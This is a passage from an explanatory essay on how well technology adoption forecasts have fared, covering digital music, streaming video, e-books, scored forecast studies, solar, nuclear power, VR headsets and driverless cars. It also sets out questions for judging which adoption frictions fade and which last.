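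Revenue then grew for eleven years in a row. IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026), from the industry's international trade body, puts 2025 revenue at $31.7 billion, with 52.4 per cent from paid streaming. In the United States, RIAA's *Year-End Recorded Revenue Report* (2026) puts streaming at 82 per cent of revenue and downloads at 2 per cent. The US total of $11.5 billion is measured at wholesale prices, so it is not comparable with the $14.3 billion of 2000.

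### How the music forecasts did

The next table compares American forecasts with sales figures from the RIAA, the American record labels' trade association, as printed in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2011). Ringtones and other mobile products complicate the comparison because they brought in almost as much as downloads in 2006, but Jupiter's early forecasts covered only downloads and subscriptions.

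| Forecast | Target year | Predicted | Outcome without mobile | Outcome with mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter, 1999 | 2003 | $147m | under about $140m | – |
| Jupiter, 2001 | 2006 | $1.9bn | $1.08bn | $1.86bn |
| Jupiter, 2002 | 2006 | $1.6bn | $1.08bn | $1.86bn |
| Forrester, 2002 | 2007 | $2.1bn | $1.46bn | $2.34bn |
| Jupiter, 2004 | 2009 | $1.7bn | $2.24bn | $2.97bn |

Jupiter's 1999 forecast for digital music was nearly right, and it was based mostly on frictions. According to ClickZ's *Digital Music's Future is in Marketing*, slow connections, missing songs, free MP3s and a shortage of portable players were holding the market back, and Jupiter expected the next few years to be only a "prelude" to mass adoption. The outcome figures are Jupiter's own later estimates, because the RIAA figures show no digital sales before 2004.

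Two years later Jupiter was much more optimistic, and its forecast for 2006 was 75 per cent too high, excluding mobile products. It also overestimated subscriptions and underestimated downloads. ClickZ's *Online Music Sales Grow, Labels Prepare for Digital Downloads* reported that Jupiter expected $1.2 billion from subscriptions and about $700 million from downloads. Subscriptions brought in $206 million and downloads $857 million.

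Forrester's *Downloads Did Not Cause The Music Slump, But They Can Cure It* described the friction in more detail. Buyers wanted music from every label, the right to copy it and the option to pay by the song, and Forrester expected the labels to resist these terms until about 2005. Apple's store met most of the conditions two years earlier, in 2003, yet Forrester's sales forecast for 2007 was still 44 per cent too high, not counting mobile products.

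In Europe the error was larger. Forrester's *Downloads Will Account For 13 Percent Of Europe's Music Market In 2007* predicted download sales of €1.3 billion in 2007. In 2006 the firm expected only €279 million for that year, so sales would have had to more than quadruple in one year to meet the earlier forecast. Forrester's *Legal Music Downloads In Europe Will Hit Nearly €4 Billion In 2011* listed incompatible formats, restrictive copy protection and inconsistent prices among the remaining hurdles.

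Forecasts became too low soon after the legal market began to work. In July 2003 Jupiter cut its forecast for online music, blaming "lackluster" digital services, according to Zee News. A year later it expected digital sales of $1.7 billion in 2009, which was 24 per cent too low even excluding mobile products. Jupiter may have given too much weight to the poor early services just as better ones arrived, though we can't tell from its published reasons. CDRinfo's *Digital Music Sales Will Hit $1.7 Billion in 2009* (2004) reported that Jupiter expected digital music to make up 12 per cent of spending. The actual share, excluding mobile products, was 29 per cent, partly because CD sales had collapsed.

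In 2008 Forrester forecast that CD sales would fall to $3.8 billion by 2012, but they had already fallen that far in 2010, according to MacTech (2011). Forrester's forecast of $4.8 billion in digital sales looks too high. By 2011 another research firm, Strategy Analytics, expected only $2.8 billion in 2012 and said digital music was growing more slowly than expected, though the two firms may not have counted the same products.

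### The subscription model that was "bankrupt"

Jobs made a good forecast and a bad one in the same interview. He could see a path to selling a billion songs a year online in the United States, and the industry sold 1.04 billion single downloads there in 2008. His bad forecast was about the subscription model, which he called "bankrupt". He argued that people had always bought their music, and that $10 a month came to $1,200 over a decade for songs that would disappear if you stopped paying.

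For years the evidence seemed to support Steve Jobs' prediction that music subscriptions would fail. CBS News' *Steve Jobs A Music Visionary*, written when iTunes had sold 6 billion songs, listed it among his correct predictions. Forrester's *Digital Music To Surpass CD Sales By 2012* forecast that subscriptions would bring in "just $459 million" in the United States in 2012. About 20 million people worldwide paid for a subscription that year, according to *Apple's streaming music problem* (Bradley, 2013). Spotify alone then grew from 15 million subscribers in 2014 to 263 million in 2024 (WIPO Magazine, 2025), and there are now 837 million users of paid accounts across all services.

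Jobs had treated the small number of subscribers as proof of a lasting preference for owning music. But in 2003, subscription services had incomplete catalogues, and subscribers had no smartphones to play the songs on. Once people could hear almost any song on a phone they already carried, many of them evidently cared less about owning music.

### Video: larger files and more alternatives

In December 2003 Jobs also ruled out an iTunes film store. "We don't think that's what people want," he said, explaining that a film took "forever to download" (MacRumors, *Steve Jobs on Music, Movies, Apple*, 2003). He told Goodell that films were a hundred times larger than music files and that high-definition discs would soon make them ten times larger again. At one megabit per second, a four-minute song at iTunes quality takes about half a minute to download, a file a hundred times larger takes 51 minutes,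 and one a thousand times larger takes more than eight hours.

Jobs also saw a difference in demand. Before iTunes, the CD was the only lawful way to buy most music, but people could already see a film at the cinema, on disc, by rental or on television. Forrester made a related argument in its 2000 report *Music And Book Industries To Lose $4.6 Billion By 2005*, that people like to collect songs and play them thousands of times but do not treat films that way. Forrester thought film studios could keep control of their work if they offered video on demand within a few years. But the executives it interviewed at 50 entertainment companies were planning copy protection and lawsuits, which it expected to fail.

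Patent licensing was harder for video than for audio. Boulton reported that the proposed royalties for the MPEG-4 video format had caused a "furor" in early 2002, two months before Dolby announced its terms for the AAC audio format.

Jobs described the slow connections as a feature of countries like the United States at the time. Apple began selling films in 2006, and Netflix, which rented discs by post, added streaming in 2007. Streaming avoided much of the delay because viewers can start watching before the whole film arrives, as long as the connection keeps up with playback.

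Replacing older television took much longer. In July 2022 streaming took 34.8 per cent of American viewing and cable 34.4 per cent, according to MPR News' *Streaming outperforms both cable and broadcast TV for the first time ever* (2022). Nielsen's *Streaming Reaches Historic TV Milestone* (2025) put streaming at 44.8 per cent in May 2025, against 44.2 per cent for broadcast and cable together. The gap widened in June (Associated Press (2025)), although TV Technology's *Nielsen* (2025) reported Nielsen's warning that the lead was almost certainly not permanent. These figures measure viewing time, so they depend on how much each household streams as well as how many households do. They also include YouTube, where much of the material never needed a licence from a film studio.

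A 2003 forecast that broadcast and cable would still dominate would have been right for 2013 but wrong for 2025.

### E-books and the 2018 tipping point

The consulting firm PwC had already overestimated e-books once. In 2000 it expected electronic books, including books printed on demand, to make up 26 per cent of all copies sold by 2004, with spending of $5.4 billion, according to *Two Studies See Healthy Book Market Ahead* (Milliot, 2000). In 2025 American publishers' revenue from e-books was still only $2.2 billion.

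PwC's forecasts were bolder after the Kindle and the iPad came out. paidContent's *What will the global e-book market look like by 2016* reported in 2012 that PwC expected e-books to make up half of the American trade market (books for general readers) by 2016. Their share in 2016 was about 17 per cent. It has since fallen to about 10 per cent, judging by the Association of American Publishers' *AAP StatShot Annual Report* and the previous year's sales in Publishers Weekly. Print still brought in 76.3 per cent of trade revenue in 2025.

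In 2014 PwC predicted that British e-book sales would overtake print by 2018, rising from £380 million to £1 billion while print fell to £912 million (Media Mergers' *Ebooks on course to outsell printed editions in UK by 2018*). Tim Waterstone, founder of the Waterstones bookshops, disagreed (The Independent's *E-books to overtake printed books by 2018, report says*). Mintel (2017) expected print sales to rise 6 per cent that year to £1.7 billion, and e-book sales to fall for the first time since it began measuring them. Its total of £2.02 billion for both formats leaves about £320 million for e-books. PwC later expected physical book sales to grow by about 1 per cent a year until 2022 (strategy+business' *Gutenberg's Revenge*).

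PwC had linked the British change to devices, expecting half the country to own a tablet or e-reader by 2018. Deloitte's *TMT Predictions 2015* (2015) cites a May 2014 survey in which 50 per cent of British adults already had a tablet and more than 30 per cent had access to an e-reader. Print still supplied about three-quarters of sales, and Deloitte correctly forecast that it would remain dominant. So a lack of devices may have slowed e-books at first, but it cannot explain why they stopped gaining on print.

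### Price, preference or missing books?

High prices are one possible explanation for the fall in e-books' share. The timing fits, since the largest publishers reached new agreements with Amazon around 2014 and 2015 that let them set the prices of their own e-books, and new e-books were often little cheaper than paper copies. If high prices were the main cause, e-books would resemble music before 2003, when the companies that owned the recordings chose terms that many customers disliked. Revenue figures alone are not enough to estimate how many readers would have switched at lower prices.

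Another explanation is that many readers prefer paper. Deloitte found that people aged 18 to 34 had turned away from CDs, DVDs and printed newspapers but not from printed books, so the resistance to e-books was not just habit among older readers. Publishers Weekly reported that e-books and digital audio made up nearly 29 per cent of adult book sales in 2025 but only 7.7 per cent of children's. Differing preferences could explain this gap, although prices also differ between types of book.

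The industry's data may also undercount e-books. The publishers' association collects its monthly figures from about 1,300 publishers (Association of American Publishers), so they leave out many self-published authors, who often publish only e-books. The association consults research on self-publishing for its annual estimate, but it is unclear how much this adds. If readers moved from publishers' e-books to self-published ones, the reported fall since 2016 would overstate the real one.

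However, the missing sales would have to be enormous for PwC's forecasts to have been right. Print brought in about $16.6 billion of American trade revenue in 2025 and e-books about $2.2 billion, so the two would be equal only if the e-book figure left out $14.4 billion of self-published sales. Even if true e-book revenue were double the recorded figure, e-books' share would be only about 18 per cent. Their share of copies sold would probably be higher, because many self-published e-books are cheap.

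### What held back music and what held back books

The sales figures and dates are well documented, but the causes are partly inferred. In music, the labels' reluctance to license and the scale of file sharing while they hesitated are both on record. We can only infer that licensing was the main friction, because faster connections and better players arrived in the same years. The inference is fairly strong, though, because file sharers were already managing with existing technology.

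The evidence that preference held back e-books is weaker. Print kept its lead after tablets became common, and younger readers liked it too, but nobody has separated the effect of readers' preference for paper from that of e-book prices. PwC expected better devices to remove a friction that was probably in part a preference for print, though the size of that part is unknown.

Readers did not object to books being digital. Digital audiobooks, which people can listen to while driving or cooking, brought American trade publishers $2.36 billion in 2024, more than e-books did.

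## Across many technologies, do forecasters expect too little or too much?

Online shopping, cloud computing, mobile phones and digital music all grew into enormous industries. Forecasts about technologies that succeed can easily be too low, so a history of such forecasts will include many that were. We can't use that history to judge how often forecasters expect too little in general.

Suppose forecasters predict that each of 100 new products will reach 30 per cent of households. Fifty of them reach 60 per cent and the other fifty vanish, so the forecasts are right on average. A historian who later studies only the fifty products that people still own will find that every forecast was 30 points too low. This is *selection bias*, an error caused by the choice of cases.

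Rosenberg's examples of misjudged inventions have the same problem, because all of them became important. *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, an article about that work, describes how Western Union turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. The company presumably also turned down patents that proved worthless, but those decisions are rarely written about.

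Some extravagant predictions that failed are also famous, so people remember errors in both directions. Several studies avoid relying on famous examples by scoring every forecast on a list, whether or not it came true.

### Scoring every forecast on a list

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reported how eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 per cent had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

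About 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computing and communication were accurate, but no more than half were accurate in any of the other eight fields. The best-rated forecasts included satellites that broadcast directly to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kahn and Wiener expected everything on their list to happen, so nearly every miss was a case of expecting too much.

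Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thinks Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, about twice the share that came true. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict the future, but Muehlhauser points out that they listed "less likely" innovations separately, which suggests they meant the main list seriously.

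The economist John Kay similarly argued that someone in 1966 who extended past progress in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. Albright attributes the good record of computing forecasts to steady gains in capability and steady falls in cost that were already visible in 1967. Forecasters who extended those trends were assuming that frictions would keep easing, and they were mostly right.

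Military forecasts did better overall. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel, about what technology would exist by 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements between 0 and 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communications and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

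These scores measure feasibility, not adoption. Judges could mark a forecast as entirely true if, in any technologically developed country, a prototype had passed its final tests, a company had put the system on sale, or anyone was using it experimentally. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because armies often wait for a war before buying new equipment in quantity. They recommend it to other researchers because counting adoption mixes a technology's maturity with market conditions. That is sensible for managing research, but someone forecasting adoption has to get market conditions right too.

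Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied dated forecasts from many sources to find what the accurate ones had in common. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of longer ones.

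Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical data were more accurate than those based on opinion. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods were best at predicting when. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger follow-up that checked 1,055 forecasts and also found that shorter-term ones were more accurate.

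Open Philanthropy then paid for a similar study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, 128 of them about technology. The success rate for technology was 37 per cent. Across all subjects it was about a third, whether the forecast looked ten years ahead or more than twenty, so accuracy did not keep falling after the sharp drop that Fye and colleagues found beyond ten years.

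Mullins uses flying cars to show how the wording of a forecast affects whether it is scored as correct. A prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 was right, because engineers had built some, but a prediction that they would be commonplace by then was wrong. Both kinds can count towards the same total, so the 37 per cent figure mixes forecasts of feasibility with forecasts of adoption.

| Study | Forecasts scored | Horizon | What counted as success | Feasibility or adoption | Result |
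|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | up to 33 years | Judges thought the innovation had appeared | Mostly feasibility | about 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–29 years | Tested, on sale or in trial use | Feasibility | average 0.76 |
| Fye and colleagues | about 300 | mostly under 20 years | Event close to the predicted date | Mixed | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins, technology only | 128 | 10 years or more | Event close to the predicted date | Mixed | 37% |

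The results are not directly comparable, because some lists were easier than others and forecasts in the last two studies also had to get the date right. Kott and Perconti report one project, TechCast, that does forecast adoption. It predicts the year in which a technology will reach 30 per cent adoption in industrialised countries, and the errors in its ten-year forecasts reportedly average between plus three years and minus one. However, TechCast apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached that level.

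### What the scores leave out

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same. This suggests that forecasters do not lean either way, but the results exclude every prediction that never came true, because a forecast has a timing error only if the event eventually happened.

The effect is clear in one part of Mullins's data, about 60 forecasts by panels of experts, nearly all from a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Only 19 came true, a median of six years earlier than predicted. A historian who studied only those 19 would conclude that experts expect too little, even though the experts were too optimistic about the other two-thirds.

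The six-year figure probably exaggerates the experts' pessimism. They predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in service since 1942. The researchers suspected that they had misunderstood forecasts of this kind. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives another example from the study. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that would be tracking spacecraft in 1985, and the researchers marked it 13 years wrong because the antennas were already in place in 1972. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

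A list of predictions also omits technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this the most serious limitation of their study and of most others like it. It makes forecasters look too optimistic, because people mostly write down what they expect to happen rather than what they expect to fail. Of the 81 military forecasts, only two were that a technology would not be available (laser weapons and electromagnetic guns). Lists like these are therefore biased in the opposite direction from histories of successful inventions.

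*The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine* describes an attempt to reduce selection bias by choosing people who were famous for something other than forecasting. Researchers scored hundreds of predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half of theirs right, and Robert Heinlein, who predicted a lot of outlandish space travel, got about 35 per cent. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was too aggressive overall, even though his forecasts included computing, which was improving quickly.

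Independent scoring matters because forecasters score their own predictions generously. According to the futurist's blog Andy Hinesight, its author's circle judged about 67 per cent of their own predictions accurate, and Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent.

### Solar power

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated solar power by a wide margin. CleanTechnica's *The Cost Of Solar Has Fallen More Quickly Than Experts Predicted* (2022) describes a study of more than 2,900 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 per cent a year and none exceeded 6 per cent, but the actual fall was 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a total fall of about 23 per cent, while the actual rate implies about 80 per cent.

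| Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020, if 2010 = 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77 |
| 6% (upper limit of the projections) | 54 |
| 15% (actual) | 20 |

Cost was the main friction for solar power. The average forecaster expected it to fall, but by so little that the average projection was still almost four times the actual cost. A forecaster who assumed no improvement at all would have done only a little worse, projecting five times the actual cost.

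*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested two ways of forecasting energy costs against actual costs in 2019. In expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for a range of likely costs. The other method uses models that extend the past relationship between a technology's cost and either time or the amount installed. The study made forecasts with these models from several past years, and their ranges contained the true cost more often than the experts' did. But the median forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, a climate research centre involved in the work.

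The models were too cautious even though they assume that costs will keep falling as they did before. Assuming that a friction will keep easing at its past rate therefore does not guarantee a high enough forecast. The authors warn against generalising, because the comparison covered ten years at most and the costs of these technologies tend to move together.

Experts also have a social reason for caution. Gambhir told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 per cent price fall in ten years, even though solar prices had already fallen that fast. Gambhir also thought that prices might reach a floor, and they did rise slightly in early 2021 when polysilicon, the main raw material, became expensive.

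That floor has not stopped them so far. By 2019 solar prices were already below what the most optimistic experts had expected for 2030, according to Econbrowser's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*. The average price of a solar module has dropped by 75 per cent since 2017, according to Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap*. Yet *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar and batteries are still too pessimistic.

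Forecasts of solar capacity were also too low. The best known come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. In 2009 it projected that the world would have about 244 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had more than 1,800 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The agency raised its projection in later editions of its annual outlook. But for years it projected that yearly installations would stay roughly flat after publication, while actual installations kept growing.

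The IEA's defence is that its scenarios are not forecasts. The 2009 figure shows what would happen if governments adopted no new energy policies, and many of the subsidies and industrial programmes that made solar cheap came later. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the figure as the agency's best guess. But a scenario that freezes policy deliberately assumes constant frictions, so readers who wanted to know what would probably happen had to adjust it. The defence also doesn't explain why people who were trying to be realistic made such inaccurate cost projections. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* also separates conditional scenarios from realistic projections, and says that the realistic ones often fail too.

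Even within renewable energy, forecasts are not always too low. Wagenvoort built a forecasting method from the growth of 120 earlier technologies and estimates that solar will supply about 80 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, with a range of 13 to 470. That central estimate is higher than nearly all the scenarios collected for the UN's climate panel. For wind, the same method gives about 5 petawatt-hours, less than many of those scenarios require.

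### Nuclear power, headsets and driverless cars

Forecasts of nuclear power were too high by a similar factor. In 1973 and 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency forecast 3,600 to 5,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000, but the actual figure was about 350. Open Philanthropy quotes a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow from 3.7 gigawatts in 1970 to 370 in 2000. This must mean nuclear power alone, because the six member countries already had far more capacity of other kinds. In 2000 those countries had roughly 90 gigawatts of nuclear power, about a quarter of the forecast.

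Several frictions became worse after these forecasts. Reactors took longer to build and cost more, partly because regulators tightened safety rules, and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 turned many voters against nuclear power. Electricity demand also grew more slowly than planners had assumed. New Space Economy cites a 2002 review finding that American energy forecasters between 1950 and 1980 often failed to allow for surprises such as the efficiency gains that followed the oil embargoes. A forecaster in 1974 who assumed that frictions would stay constant would have overestimated the growth of nuclear power, and one who expected them to ease would have overestimated it even more.

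Sales of virtual reality headsets fell far short of an early forecast. In April 2016 the research firm IDC predicted that companies would ship more than 110 million virtual and augmented reality headsets in 2020. IDC's later figures imply that about 6 million shipped. Good headsets became cheaper over that period. The Oculus Rift cost $599 in 2016 and needed a powerful computer, while the Quest 2 cost $299 in 2020 and needed none. Lower prices probably helped, since sales nearly doubled in 2021, but sales that year were still only about a tenth of IDC's forecast for 2020. IDC seems to have overestimated how many people wanted a headset at all, and no assumption about price would have corrected that.

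Driverless cars are a more complicated case. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce fully autonomous cars for ride services by 2021, and John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that such cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020. These forecasters were all selling something, and New Space Economy notes that companies may describe a product as nearly ready to attract customers or capital. An independent forecaster might have been more careful. For instance, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars at the start of 2018 and promised to score them every year for 32 years, beginning with Brooks (2019), *Predictions Scorecard*.

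Someone who had predicted only that driverless taxis would exist by 2020 would have been right. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, that October. Adoption took much longer. In November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Lyft alone carried more than 800 million rides in 2024, or about 15 million a week, so Waymo's weekly total is about 3 per cent of Lyft's.

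The frictions have not eased steadily either. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. This record did not prevent the restriction, because the regulator was responding to particular failures.

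### Field and horizon

Forecasters have most often expected too little of computing, communications and solar power, and too much of transport, space travel, nuclear power and new ways of living. Both groups have exceptions. For example, Kurzweil's forecasts and dot-com-era forecasts of online shopping were too high. The pattern comes partly from how researchers chose their cases, and nobody has measured the accuracy of adoption forecasts across many fields with one method.

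The evidence fits poorly with Amara's law, which says that people expect too much of new technologies in the short run and too little in the long run. People did expect too much of headsets and driverless cars within five years. But forecasters underestimated how far solar costs would fall within ten years, and the 1967 list and the nuclear forecasts were too optimistic over about thirty years. Fye and colleagues found that longer-range forecasts were less accurate, but among the events that did happen, they found no tendency to expect them too early or too late.

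None of these studies isolates the constant-friction assumption. New Space Economy lists the nine attributes in the work by Fye and colleagues:

- the method, the horizon and the type of prediction
- the technology's field, maturity and complexity
- the region the forecast came from, the region it was about and the type of publication

That list doesn't record whether the forecaster expected today's problems to last, and neither do the six attributes Mullins used. Solar power comes closest to a test, because a cost projection shows in numbers how quickly the forecaster thinks a friction will ease. For most other technologies, someone would have to check the original documents to work out what each forecaster assumed. Open Philanthropy thinks Mullins's collection, whose spreadsheets list the source of every forecast, could be useful to anyone who wants to judge the forecasts by another method.

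## What separates frictions that fade from frictions that last?

Frictions faded for solar but lasted for nuclear power, so a forecaster who assumed that they always fade, or that they always last, would have been badly wrong about one of the two. To tell which frictions will last, forecasters need questions they can answer before they know the outcome.

In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that a forecaster needs a theory of why a product will or won't improve, and why people will or won't change their behaviour. He thinks that dismissing a new product because it doesn't work or looks like a toy has no predictive value, and neither does replying that people once said the same about aircraft and telephones. Some apparent toys changed the world, and others never became anything more.

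The cases of online shopping, cloud computing, phones and digital media suggest five questions to ask about a friction:

1. Is it shrinking at a measured rate, with room left before a known limit?
2. Does someone who would profit from removing it have the power to do so?
3. Does removing it depend on complements, other firms or the law?
4. Will some users tolerate it and pay for improvements?
5. Is it a defect of the product or a preference of the users?

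By the forecast date, a friction will be in one of four states. Someone may have *removed* it, as phone makers and operators did by cutting the high price of early handheld phones. People may have *worked around* it, as early online shoppers did by ordering on a website and posting a cheque. People may *tolerate* it, as smartphone owners tolerate nightly charging and most cloud customers tolerate lock-in. Or it may be *still binding*, as the shortage of radio spectrum was for mobile phones throughout the 1970s.

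The first three questions help predict whether anyone will remove a friction, and the fourth whether people will tolerate it. The fifth is about whether removing it would raise adoption much. A forecaster therefore can't just count the encouraging answers. Early phone batteries, for instance, would have done badly on the first question, but people bought the phones anyway.

### Improvement with room left

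Evans compares the Wright brothers' first aircraft, which flew about 200 metres, with the Rocket Belt, a jet pack of the early 1960s that flew for 21 seconds. Nothing in physics stopped aircraft from improving quickly, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years after the Wrights' flight. The Rocket Belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so a half-hour flight would have needed nearly two tonnes, too much for anyone to carry on their back. Engineers knew this at the time, so the comparison doesn't rely on hindsight.

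To judge whether a friction will fade, forecasters must in most cases rely on measurements of it over time. The slow connections that led Steve Jobs to rule out film downloads had been getting faster for years and could still get much faster. *Tipping Points*, a guide from the consulting firm Bain, reports that electric-car battery packs were already cheaper in 2017 than analysts had forecast for 2020. Bain blames the method of adding up the cost of each part, because no analyst can foresee all the savings that thousands of engineers will find. Bain has a stake in this explanation because it sells forecasting advice, but the solar forecasts were wrong in the same direction.

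A trend can also stop early, and it is hard to tell where. In 2020 Evans thought driverless cars might have stalled, with the last 10 per cent of the problem taking 90 per cent of the effort and perhaps needing a new invention. Waymo's growth since then suggests the technology had more room to improve than Evans feared.

### Power and profit

Frictions tend to fade quickly when the people who can remove them would gain from doing so. Browser makers, banks and shops all wanted secure card payment, and it arrived almost at once. Apple and AT&T both wanted more iPhone customers, and within about a year AT&T was paying part of the phone's price.

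The music labels could have licensed their songs for sale online, but they were earning good money from CDs, and legal downloads took more than a decade to become popular. Cloud lock-in has lasted even longer. Only the providers can make their systems easy to leave, and they profit when customers stay. In both cases, a forecaster could have seen early on that the companies able to remove the friction had little reason to do so.

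These interests can change. In *Friction Complicates Tech Adoption*, published in strategy+business, Daniel Gross argues that as an industry grows, governments become more likely to pass policies that help it grow further. The United States extended its tax credits for renewable energy at the end of 2015, when the industry was already large, and installations then grew faster than forecasters had expected.

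### Complements and the old technology

The most systematic evidence comes from *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016), which studies the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. These machines, called lithography tools, shine light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating called the resist. Chipmakers buy the tool from one company but also need suitable masks and resists to use it, so masks and resists are the tool's complements.

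Ten new generations of tool went on sale between 1972 and 2009. Each could print finer detail than the tool it was meant to replace, and customers knew this and wanted the improvement. Some took over the market within a few years, but others never did.

Adner and Kapoor explain the difference with two factors. One is whether the new tool needed new masks and resists, which they judged by counting trade-journal articles about problems with them. The other is how much the old tool could still improve, which they judged by how much finer its detail became after the new tool went on sale. They measured each takeover's speed in years from the new tool's first sale until its yearly market share passed the old tool's. They also interviewed 32 industry experts.

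| | Old tool could improve little | Old tool could improve a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Existing masks and resists would do | 3 years on average (4 cases) | 7 years (1 case) |
| New masks and resists needed | Neither new tool replaced the old one (2 cases) | More than 11 years on average (3 cases, one of them still unsuccessful in 2011) |

The DUV 248 generation shows how the two factors combine. It went on sale in 1988 but took eleven years to lead the market. It needed a new kind of resist, and research on that resist peaked only in 1994. Meanwhile, a new type of mask let the older tools print 350-nanometre details instead of 500-nanometre ones, so DUV 248 had to compete with a better technology than the one it was designed to replace.

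The pattern is clear, but it comes from ten cases in one industry, and one cell of the table contains a single case. Both measures also use information from after the new tool went on sale, so a forecaster could not have filled in the table on launch day. Every customer wanted finer detail, so the study can't show what happens when users don't want what the new technology offers.

The study shows that forecasters should ask how much the old technology can still improve, which they easily forget when they list a new product's faults. In an interview with the online magazine Knowledge at Wharton, Kapoor gave the example of petrol cars, which became far more fuel-efficient than people had expected. Hybrid cars also spread faster than fully electric ones because drivers could use them without waiting for charging stations.

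Dependence on the law can delay a technology just as long, as the disputes over radio spectrum did with mobile phones.

### Users who accept it as it is

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the Harvard business professor Clayton Christensen explained that customers who already get more than they need from an old product may switch to one that is worse on the usual measure but better in some other way.

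One of Christensen's examples is the small disk drive used in early desktop computers. In 1980 it held 5 or 10 megabytes, far too little for minicomputer makers. Desktop makers cared more about size and price, so they bought it. Their orders paid for improvements until small drives held enough for minicomputers too.

Mobile phones followed a similar path, except that their first customers were demanding and had no alternative. Early business users paid high bills for heavy phones with poor coverage, and their money helped build the networks that everyone else later joined. Online grocers had no such customers, because few households would pay what it cost to deliver fresh food.

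A friction that affects other people can last even when customers tolerate it. Waymo's passengers are happy to ride in its cars, but California barred the cars from freeways anyway.

### Defect or preference?

In another version of the essay, Evans notes that people who call something a toy may mean that it doesn't work or that it won't matter even if it does. Engineers can fix only the first problem. E-books probably suffer partly from the second, because many readers like paper.

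This is the hardest of the five questions because either kind of friction can cause low sales. Steve Jobs saw few people paying for music subscriptions and concluded that people wanted to own their music, but the main problem was that the early services were poor.

One way to tell whether a friction will fade or last is to look at what people do once they are past the obstacle that forecasters blame. File sharers did not have to wait for the labels to sell music online, and the scale of their swapping showed that the demand was real. By contrast, owning a tablet did not turn most British readers away from print. The method is imperfect, since file sharers paid nothing and e-books were often expensive.

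### Fading after the forecast date

A friction can be certain to fade and still outlast the forecast horizon, as with electric power in factories. Suppose a device costs $1,000, most people would buy it at $200, and its price falls by 15 per cent a year, as the cost of solar power did in the 2010s. It would cost about $444 after five years and about $197 after ten. The price is therefore a lasting friction for a five-year forecast but a fading one for a ten-year forecast.

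Evans notes that a forecaster can sometimes see that a technology will work but should also see that it is twenty years away. Examples include the virtual reality headsets of the 1980s and 1990s and Apple's early pocket computer, the Newton. Faster chips were bound to make such devices useful eventually, but anyone who built a business on them at the time was too early.

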